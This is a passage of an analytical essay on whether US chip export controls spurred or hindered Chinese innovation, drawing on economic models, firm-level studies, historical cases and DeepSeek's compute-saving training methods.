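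Controls can cut off knowledge as well as goods. A factory that buys a foreign machine usually also gets training and visits from the supplier's engineers, and the October 2022 rule restricted American help of this kind. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of Chinese and American patents. Greater exposure to American import tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings and made Chinese patents less similar to American ones, especially recent ones. But tariffs on Chinese goods shrink the market Chinese firms sell to, while chip controls enlarge it for some of them, so the fall in filings is weak evidence about chip controls. The fall in similarity to recent American patents is more relevant, although it may partly reflect firms redesigning products for other markets.

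Some of the extra research only replaces what firms could previously buy. If Chinese engineers spend three years reproducing a component that a Dutch or American company already sells, the work raises China's research spending and perhaps its patent count. It also makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers, which Beijing may value highly. But Chinese factories end up with a component they could have bought three years earlier without the controls, and the engineers have not spent that time on something new. Research spending and patent counts can therefore rise while the technology firms use gets worse.

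### Were the firms already efficient?

Chinese labs wanted to train models cheaply even before the October 2022 export controls, so they already had a reason to look for any method that would save money when chips were plentiful. If this objection is right, a shortage can redirect research but can't increase its total benefits without some loss elsewhere.

Acemoglu states the point formally for a competitive economy in which each firm chooses its own technology, pays the full cost and receives the full benefit. Let Y now be output after subtracting the cost of technology, and θ* the technology that firms choose. A small change in K changes Y by

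dY/dK = ∂Y/∂K + (∂Y/∂θ)(∂θ*/∂K).

The first term is the direct effect of having more or fewer chips, and the second is the effect of the resulting change in technology. Because firms have already chosen the θ that maximises Y, ∂Y/∂θ is zero and the second term disappears. If a lab moves ten researchers from improving data to saving compute, it gives up what they would have discovered about data, and for a small move the loss cancels the gain. After a large cut in compute, redirecting research does reduce the harm, but it can't leave the lab better off than before, because the lab could have made the same move when it had more chips.

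The result depends on firms bearing all the costs and receiving all the benefits of their research, which they rarely do. When a lab publishes a method, or its engineers move to a competitor, other firms benefit from research they didn't fund. Each lab then does less research than would be best for the industry, and a shortage that pushes all of them to do more can bring a real gain. Acemoglu finds the same when a single company supplies the technology. In his model, the supplier weighs the cost of an invention against its own profit, while the economy gains more than twice that profit.

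Economists have similarly debated the Porter hypothesis, the claim that stricter environmental rules can make firms more productive. In Acemoglu's version, regulating a single firm cannot raise its profit if the firm was already maximising it, but regulating a whole industry can make every firm more profitable. In his model, tighter rules are certain to improve technology only when there is little regulation to begin with. Under heavier regulation, firms may adopt green technology beyond the point where it adds to output. Chinese firms could likewise adopt domestic chips beyond the point where the switch makes them more productive.

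Fixed costs can explain why the response to a shortage is sudden and lasting. Suppose that writing good software for a new Chinese chip costs $2 billion and the chip's designer earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales. The designer needs $10 billion of sales to break even. If competition from Nvidia limits its sales to $6 billion, it will not write the software. If the controls raise its sales to $15 billion, it will write the software, which will still exist even if Washington later lifts the controls. Buyers will meanwhile have had to use worse chips, so China gains overall only if the software is worth more than what those buyers lost.

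A lack of coordination among developers can hold back a domestic chip even when money is available. Developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software partly because other developers do, which gives them shared tools and experienced colleagues. A Chinese alternative might serve them almost as well if everyone switched, but the first to switch would face most of the difficulty. A chip shortage can solve this problem if it forces many firms to switch at once.

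State funding can increase chip research because the government can draw on money from outside the industry. But this takes engineers and money away from other uses, so total Chinese innovation rises by less than chip research does, and may not rise at all. The funding is a net gain if Beijing had been spending too little on chips by its own standards.

These replies work better for domestic chips than for algorithmic efficiency. A chip industry has high fixed costs, depends on shared software and attracts state money. Labs everywhere already had strong commercial reasons to make training cheaper, and many efficiency methods require no new factory or agreement among firms. Spillovers between labs are the best remaining reason to expect a shortage to produce a real gain in efficiency.

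### A model in which both countries lose

*Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) uses a model to estimate whether the extra research outweighs the lost knowledge. The model covers 17 large economies, counting the European Union as one, plus the rest of the world, and divides each economy into 23 sectors. In the model, firms compete to supply each good most cheaply, and larger expected profits draw more people into research.

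Ideas also travel between countries through trade. The flow of ideas from one country to another is proportional to η^ν, where η is the supplier's share of the buyer's purchases. Ma and colleagues estimated ν from patent citations, which show whose ideas inventors build on. Learning from each other may also lead countries to trade more, so the researchers used changes in trade that had other causes, such as improvements in aircraft. Their main estimate of ν is 0.307, so halving a supplier's share of purchases weakens the flow of its ideas by about 19%.

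In a simplified version of the model with two identical countries, a small export tax imposed by one country increases research in the other, because firms there face less foreign competition. But research in the taxing country falls by more than it rises in the other, because the taxing country's firms lose customers. Since the two countries learn from each other, technology declines in both.

Ma and colleagues represented American export controls as a tax of 30% or 100% on exports to China from six broad sectors with military uses. Their results for computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips, and for national income are:

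| Change compared with no controls | 30% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology, computers and electronics | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Chinese research, computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| American technology, computers and electronics | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| American research, computers and electronics | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| Chinese real income | −0.39% | −0.82% |
| American real income | −0.06% | −0.05% |

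Chinese research increases in some of the other taxed sectors, such as chemicals and machinery, but it falls in electronics, the sector most relevant to chips. This is probably because Chinese electronics firms fall behind technologically, lose sales and so earn less from research. American electronics technology hardly changes, though it improves slightly with the higher tax. The 30% tax costs China 0.42% of its income if research is held constant in every country, and 0.39% if research can adjust. Changes in research therefore offset only about 7% of China's loss.

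Ma and colleagues checked their model by simulating the fall in trade barriers between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. In the model, Chinese sectors that faced more import competition increased research more slowly but improved their technology faster, as earlier studies had found in real data. This check covers trade opening, and closing trade may not simply reverse its effects. In a later version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) also validated the model on American export controls and again found slower technological progress in both countries.

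The model assumes that research requires people but no compute, so export controls cannot reduce the number of experiments, and the model may understate China's loss. It also leaves out learning by doing and any new Chinese subsidies, which could lead it to overstate the loss. It represents the controls as a tax on a sector that includes computers and optical equipment, a crude stand-in for refusing licences for the best AI chips. The results compare long-run outcomes, not the first few years. For AI chips, the direction of the effects and the mechanisms behind them are therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

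The best American policy in the model also depends heavily on what Washington wants. If it cared only about American income, it would subsidise exports of computers and electronics to China by 65%, because the larger market would pay for more American research. If it also counted Chinese losses as a benefit, at a tenth of the weight of American gains, it would tax those exports at 500%, the highest rate the researchers allowed.

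### When the response erodes American leverage

The result for Chinese technology reversed when Ma and colleagues removed the flow of ideas between countries from their simplified model. An export tax then raised technology in the target country and lowered it in the country that imposed the tax. The target's firms still gained customers and did more research, but they no longer lost foreign knowledge. The two countries had started with equal technology, so the controlling country fell behind. The target still ended up poorer because it paid more for its imports.

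Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether Chinese firms learn by buying American goods or in other ways. Chipmakers learn a lot from the suppliers of their machines, so the version with knowledge flows probably fits the equipment controls better. A lab learns much less about training models from buying an Nvidia chip than from reading papers or studying open-weight models, and the chip controls leave both available. Labs therefore probably lose little knowledge of training methods, and the experiments they can no longer run matter more.

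Better Chinese substitutes would also change how strict the controls should be. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, calculate the best export tax on goods with both military and civilian uses. In their illustration, about 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China ends up serving the Chinese military, and about 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. A tax makes both the military's chips and the returning electronics more expensive. To set one part of the tax, the government weighs these two effects against each other and divides the difference by the elasticity of import demand, which measures how readily buyers turn to alternatives. If the elasticity doubles, that part of the tax halves. They treat the elasticity as fixed, but if controls lead China to develop better chips, the controls become less effective each year.

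China can also weaken the controls without inventing anything. In *Who Starts the Trade War?* (Wang and Zhou, 2020), one country bans exports of a strategic good that only it can make, such as advanced semiconductors. The other responds by letting foreign manufacturers into its market only if they hand over technology. Under certain conditions the manufacturers accept, because access to the market is worth more to them than keeping the technology secret, even though their own government would prefer them to refuse. Both countries end up worse off than under free trade, but neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

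## What happened to innovation under earlier controls?

Theory alone cannot show whether shortages have sped up or slowed innovation in China. Economists have compared Chinese firms hit by other American restrictions with similar firms that kept their access, but the results conflict. Older cases involving cotton, computers and rare earths provide less precise evidence, but enough time has passed to see whether the targets caught up.

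### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that controls can increase innovation. The paper is about an American rule of June 2007 that covered certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would use the goods for military purposes. Many could not trace their customers' ties to the army, so they avoided the sales.

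A draft of the rule from July 2006 covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed each category's military usefulness, the size of American exports and the availability of other suppliers. It then dropped 18 categories, leaving 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones, about 10,400 firms in all. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the rule as

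(change in the affected firms) − (change in the comparison firms).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a nationwide boom in patenting. The result is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to other firms, and their imports of those goods from the whole world by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up the difference. Over the years to 2013, the affected firms' spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and other applications by 41.6%, which suggests that firms did more than replace the missing inputs. Granted patents also rose. Plain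 copying probably does not explain the increase, because Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known abroad since 2008.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the affected firms' Chinese suppliers. Suppliers that made the controlled kinds of goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those goods, while their R&D spending and other patents did not rise significantly.

These percentages are increases on small numbers. Before 2007 the average supplier filed about 0.02 related applications a year, so a 361% rise is only 0.07 more. For the importers, the 41.3% rise is about 0.1 more applications a year, or one more for every ten firms. The supplier sample may also contain too many successes. Records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, and a supplier that had developed a good substitute by then was more likely to have affected firms as customers.

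The figure for R&D is less certain than the figures for patents. Only 32% of the importers reported any R&D before 2007, and a logarithm cannot handle zeros, so the researchers used a similar function that can:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1)).

With this function, a firm that starts doing R&D adds more to the estimate if spending is recorded in smaller units. The share of firms with any R&D rose by 3.6 percentage points, so using units a thousand times smaller would add 0.036 × ln(1,000), or about 0.25, to the original estimate of 0.395. The reported increase would then be about 90% instead of 49%. The choice of unit does not change the direction of the effect, but the exact percentage means little. When each affected firm was matched with a comparison firm of similar size, growth, R&D and patenting, the increases in patents and inventors were statistically significant, but the rise in R&D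 spending no longer was.

Chinese policy may also have treated the two groups differently. In 2006 Beijing began a 15-year programme to promote domestic technology, and the categories that stayed on the American list mainly had more military value. If the programme favoured the same technologies, some of the extra research would have happened anyway. The researchers accounted for changes in trade, tariffs and state ownership, but their main estimates do not account for every industry-specific change from year to year.

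Even if the rule caused all of the extra patents, the affected firms were not better off. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other firms. The goods it covered were also easier to replace than frontier chips. They included some semiconductors, but American companies could sell all of these goods to China without a licence before the rule.

### Firms on the Entity List

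Unlike the 2007 rule, the Entity List targets named organisations, and it covers nearly everything subject to American export rules. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year before 2018, but has added an average of 140 a year since.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, found that listing reduced innovation. It matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patent records. After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by later citations.

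The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Firms without such partners patented as much as before, or somewhat more. The decline was also smaller for firms with the largest patent stocks in their industry, and in sectors where Chinese technology was closer to American technology. Listing therefore seems to have hurt innovation mainly by cutting firms off from knowledge. That loss may matter less as Chinese science improves. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million research papers through shared scientific phrases, to trace which country's science the inventions drew on.

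Cao and colleagues also found that patents rose modestly among Chinese firms in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields draw on. This fits the supplier result from 2007, since in both cases the firms that innovated more could provide what the targets had lost. But patents fell modestly among unlisted Chinese firms in the sanctioned fields and in the fields that build on them.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that publicly traded manufacturers raised their R&D intensity by 16.58% in the year after listing. They attributed the rise partly to government subsidies and to firms taking more risks. But the extra spending had little or even a negative effect on the firms' innovation output.

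R&D intensity, measured here as R&D divided by total assets, can rise because a firm shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, therefore looked at R&D and assets separately, using publicly traded firms from 2015 to 2022. After matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones, they found no significant change in R&D spending, while total assets fell by about 6%. With constant R&D, that fall would raise the ratio by about 6%, more than a third of the increase that Hu and colleagues found. The fall in assets was not significant under a second method, but neither method showed a significant rise in R&D. Listed firms did not clearly spend more on research even though their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

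Huawei is the usual example of a firm that responded to sanctions by investing in research. According to Hayakawa and Yang, its R&D spending grew from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending grew about 19% a year before the US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and 12% a year afterwards. R&D reached an unusually high share of revenue only after the sanctions had hurt sales. These figures don't prove that listing either encouraged or held back Huawei's research, since spending was already rising and growth often slows at large firms.

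Listed firms also seem to become much smaller. Albertson and colleagues estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, averaged over about five years. The reduction in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that they survived by shrinking. But the study covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, and it leaves out firms that failed quickly because it required at least three years of published accounts after listing.

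Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in income, but they followed firms for only about a year after listing. They also counted every publicly traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, including sister companies that could still legally buy American goods, which would make the average effect smaller.

### Why the studies disagree

The main results on R&D and patents are:

| Study | Control | R&D | Patent applications |
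|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on products | +49.1% (not significant in matched sample) | +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | not studied | −9.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Entity List | +16.58%, as a ratio | little or no gain |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | no significant change | not studied |

Other studies of the Entity List have found that innovation increased. Albertson and colleagues cite four, including one by Hu and colleagues, that report increases in R&D intensity, patents or other measures. A preliminary paper, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), found that listed firms, other importers of the same goods and Chinese suppliers all increased their R&D and patenting.

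Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing two kinds of control. A ban on a product affects everyone who buys it, so a Chinese firm that develops a substitute can sell it to a whole industry. When a ban targets one firm, its competitors can still buy American goods, and its customers and research partners may switch to those competitors. The market for a substitute is then smaller, and the targeted firm has less income to develop one. The chip controls combine the two kinds. Chinese AI labs mainly face a ban on products, while Huawei faces that ban and is also on the Entity List.

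Patents are a poor measure of innovation in either case. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a Chinese type of patent for minor improvements that is easier to get, while Cao and colleagues excluded them. A firm can also file fewer patents without inventing less. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applications to the American patent office fell by between 5% and 40% in the technologies the United States had restricted. It attributes the drop to Chinese firms losing American customers, which gave them less reason to innovate for that market. But a firm that expects to sell less in a country also has less reason to protect its existing inventions there. Patents are an even poorer measure for AI labs, because researchers usually publish new training methods as papers or keep them secret.

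The firms' starting points matter too. The 2007 rule covered goods that were not especially sensitive, and many of the importers could probably develop adequate substitutes with ordinary engineering. Firms on the Entity List often work on technology where the United States has a clear lead. In the World Bank study, the effect on their innovation depended on how far behind they were and how much they relied on American partners. By this reasoning, strong AI labs with few American partners should lose less innovation than Chinese chipmakers, which are further behind and depend more on foreign suppliers.

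Choosing a comparison group is especially hard for the Entity List because Washington does not pick firms at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed. Such firms might have raised their R&D faster than others anyway, and a study that does not match them with similar unlisted firms would attribute that growth to the sanctions. Hayakawa and Yang criticise Hu and colleagues for this reason. But the controls may also affect the matched unlisted firms. If those firms invest in research because they fear being listed next, the comparison understates the innovation the controls caused. If they win customers from the listed firms, the comparison exaggerates the damage to Chinese industry as a whole.

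The measured effect can also depend on how long a study follows firms. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied publicly traded firms from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls reduced innovation in the short term by lowering the quality of imported products, shrinking overseas business and crowding out R&D. In the long run, the controls pushed firms to spend more on their own research.

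The World Bank estimates and those of Hayakawa and Yang are stronger evidence about the Entity List than the unmatched results, and they show no general surge in innovation among its targets. The 2007 study is better evidence about product bans, and the increase in patents it finds remains after matching. It makes it plausible that Chinese importers and suppliers did more research, but it does not show that their products improved enough to replace the American ones.

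The 2007 result also depended on Chinese firms being unable to find enough of the controlled goods elsewhere, but they later could find chipmaking equipment elsewhere. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries in the supply chain rose by 66.2%. Chinese factories that could buy European and Japanese machines had less immediate need for Chinese ones, although some were probably stockpiling in case those sales stopped too.

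### Cotton spinning in Napoleonic France

During the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815), France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. British cotton yarn still got through, but by longer routes, which raised costs sharply in northern France and much less in the south. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to measure how protection from British competition affected mechanised spinning, which Britain had invented and France had been slow to adopt.

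Regions with more protection built more spinning capacity. A region at the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs added more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average region's capacity when the blockade ended. Each additional spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Spinning machines wore out within about a decade, so the original investment cannot explain this lasting effect. Firms in regions with more spinning were also more productive 30 years later, probably because they learned from experience and from one another.

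Comparing regions cannot show how much France gained as a whole, because some spinning may have moved from the south to the north, and capacity in some southern regions did shrink. But French exports of cotton goods later grew even relative to British exports, so France had at least partly caught up, though tariffs still protected its home market. The wider benefits faded over time. In the published version, Juhász (2018) found that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the century, but not later.

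Britain also banned the export of spinning machinery until 1843 and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. The French had blueprints and help from some English and Irish engineers, but they lacked practical experience. France therefore lagged while it could not buy the machines, and progressed once the blockade also gave its spinners a protected market.

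Chinese chipmakers are in a similar position, with less competition from Nvidia at home but limited access to foreign machines. But an early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and could be built from a blueprint by a good workshop, while the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips cost well over $100 million each and depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers. As Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017), the case for protecting young industries applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. China's chipmakers are clearly behind it, but its AI labs are much closer.

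### Computers in the Soviet Union and France

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom, and the restricted goods included computers. Soviet engineers at first did well with their own designs. The BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second, around a third as many as the fastest American computer of the time.

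In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main series of computers on IBM's System/360, which had come out in 1964. This gave Soviet users a large body of existing software, but it also left their engineers copying a design that IBM was already improving. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s. The lag grew as computing came to depend on tiny, reliable chips made in huge numbers, and by the 1980s the Soviet Union was far behind in both chips and personal computers.

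The Soviet Union coped for a time and then fell behind, but the controls were only one cause. Soviet factories had little reason to please customers or introduce new products, ministries competed with one another, and components were often unreliable. Soviet agencies also got around the controls by buying or stealing a good deal of Western equipment. Chinese firms face strong competition and sell to a huge market, so the Soviet case is weak evidence that China will fall behind in the same way. It does show that a country with excellent engineers and a determined government can still fail to keep up in making chips.

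The French case comes closer to testing whether controls lead a country to build its own industry. In the mid-1960s the US government refused to let the American company Control Data sell its most powerful computers to the French nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul to build a national computer industry, and supported a new company called CII. The refusal was one reason for the plan, but many French politicians were already worried about depending on the United States, and the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964.

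CII began by selling a machine designed by an American company, and it relied on state orders and subsidies. It had not become a serious competitor to IBM by 1976, when it merged with Honeywell-Bull, which the American firm Honeywell partly owned. The American refusal helped to start an industrial programme that outlasted the refusal by years but did not produce a competitive industry. France still achieved the military aim that the refusal was meant to obstruct, testing its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

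### Rare earths after 2010

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and catalysts. China produced nearly all of the world's supply, and prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. They stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

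*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use less of the rare earths or replace them, beyond the general growth in patenting in the same industries. Carmakers such as Toyota, Honda and Tesla announced such efforts as early as 2010. Industries that depended more on rare earths also increased their exports faster. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained 0.35 percentage points of annual export growth between 2010 and 2018, compared with the years before China's export restrictions. Similar industries in China, which still had plentiful rare earths, did not make the same gain.

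In a model built to estimate the value of this innovation, China's restrictions caused large losses in other countries when technology was held fixed, but almost none when firms could redirect their research. This is the clearest case of a restriction that failed because its targets learned to use less of the scarce input, as critics of the chip controls expect Chinese labs to do.

Several differences make a similar result less likely for AI chips. Alfaro and colleagues found that manufacturers could not easily replace rare earths with labour, which encourages research into using less of them. Most products contain only small amounts of the metals, so even a large price rise left firms with enough money for that research. Compute is one of an AI lab's largest costs, and the lab also needs it to test new methods. The rare-earth restrictions affected companies worldwide, including the most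 advanced manufacturers in Japan, Europe and the United States, which could share the work of finding alternatives. The chip controls affect mainly Chinese companies, while the leading chip designers face no such shortage.

The countries China targeted became better at using rare earths but did not catch up in producing them. China still mines about 60% of the world's supply and does about 90% of the processing. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of six rare earths and of magnets made from them.

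## Did the chip controls speed up efficiency research in Chinese AI labs?

Chinese labs have done a lot of research on algorithmic efficiency since October 2022, but so have labs in countries that face no chip controls. The controls influenced some of the engineering, though there is little evidence that they made Chinese labs more efficient than they would otherwise have become.

Most of the argument is about DeepSeek, a lab that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it said cost $5.6 million to train. R1, a version of V3 that reasons step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, and commentators were arguing about whether the controls had backfired.

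### How DeepSeek's methods save compute

V3's largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek divided most of V3's parameters into blocks called experts. In nearly every layer, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and the token also passes through one expert that all tokens share. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

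*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) calculates that training V3, a mixture-of-experts model, takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta. But mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. It also adds traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to be sent to the ones that process it.

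DeepSeek also reduced the memory that a model uses during a conversation. For each earlier token, a model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new word. V3 mainly stores one much shorter list, c, and works from that:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c.

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the Ws are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. This method, multi-head latent attention, needs about 70 kilobytes of memory per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chips must do more arithmetic to save this memory, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

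Much of V3's training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the calculation speed. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so engineers multiply the numbers by a scaling factor to make them fit. If a whole table shares one factor, a single very large value can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own factor. It also moved the running totals of long sums to 32-bit precision after every 128 terms, because the chip's 8-bit circuits lose too much accuracy. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the training error in trial runs stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit models.

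The lab also kept its chips busy while data travelled between them. In V3's training, exchanging data took about as long as calculating, so doing the two in turn would take about twice as long as doing them at once. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work so that the chips calculate with one batch of data while they send another. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four of eight servers, so that fewer copies of it had to cross the slow network between servers.

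### Which methods answer the limits of the H800

The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links between the chips in a server, which run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Nvidia left the memory speed and the arithmetic speed for AI work unchanged. A method that compensates for the slower links should therefore reduce traffic between the chips in a server.

In the clearest example, DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it because the H800's links made it inefficient. The engineers then had to save memory in other ways so that each chip could hold its share of the model.

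Using 8-bit numbers and overlapping communication with calculation also help with slow links, but they would help on any chip. Sending each token to at most four servers mainly reduces traffic on the network between servers, which the H800's design did not slow down. The links inside an H800 server are about four times as fast as that network. Inside an H100 server they would be about nine times as fast, so the limit would be at least as useful there.

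V3's two largest savings are in memory and arithmetic, neither of which Nvidia had reduced on the H800. Compressed attention saves memory. Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but requires more communication between chips, which is the H800's weakness.

Mixture of experts does suit a lab with too few chips of any kind, and the controls may have mattered more here. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. This is the most direct evidence from DeepSeek that outside rules limited its training. But the lab did not invent its main ideas in response to the controls. Google researchers had published on mixture-of-experts language models since 2017, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek improved these ideas considerably and made them work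 together at large scale.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That is 11 times as many, as Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek v3*, although both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

Nearly all of the saving in GPU-hours came from using fewer parameters per token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Llama took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is 11 times as many and matches the ratio of GPU-hours. Chips in both projects therefore averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. DeepSeek's work on 8-bit numbers and communication only brought its H800s up to the pace of Meta's H100s. Epoch AI estimated that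 V3's training reached only about 23% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently.

The factor of 11 is a poor measure of how far DeepSeek was ahead of American labs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". Meta had up to 16,000 H100s and could run the extra operations, so part of the difference is efficiency that it knowingly gave up. Llama also came out five months earlier. However, V3 was the better model on most tests, so Meta would have needed even more compute to match it with the same methods.

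DeepSeek's figure also covers only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American non-profit lab Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the experiments probably took two to four times as much compute as the reported total. V3 also learned from examples written by one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, and the figure excludes the cost of developing that model.

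### The argument that scarcity caused the gains

In *DeepSeek represents a challenge to US tech oligopolies* (2025), the law professor Angela Zhang argued that the restrictions had the opposite of their intended effect, spurring the kinds of innovation that would let Chinese firms challenge American ones. John Villasenor explained how this might work in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by filling more buildings with chips, so they worked on training methods instead.

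This is the induced-innovation argument, and DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism fits it. But Villasenor inferred the cause from the fact that efficient methods appeared in a country short of chips, and did not estimate what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen agrees that Chinese firms prioritized methods suited to the H800 because those were their most attractive option. But he points out that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency and had a huge financial incentive to do so. He adds that China might have been much further ahead without the controls.

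In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim also rejected the claim that the controls had backfired. They cited the experiments lost to limited compute, and argued that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because such start-ups usually also have less money and fewer researchers.

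DeepSeek was not especially short of chips while it developed V3. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the first export controls, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the lab had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. Heim and Huang argued in ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably needed this large stock to find its efficient methods by trial and error. If they are right, tighter controls in 2022 would have made V3 less likely.

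DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips" (Heim and Huang's translation). This suggests he thought the controls hurt his company overall, but the chip shortage could still have pushed its research toward efficiency.

A less famous remark of Liang's is better evidence about efficiency. He said that Chinese labs needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that their less efficient use of data doubled this again, to four times as much. Allen attributes this handicap to the H800, but a slower chip doesn't make a model learn less from each page of text, so at least the second doubling must have come from methods or data. If Liang was right, Chinese labs were less efficient than the leading American ones almost two years after the controls began.

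### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

The usual baseline comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to about a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year.

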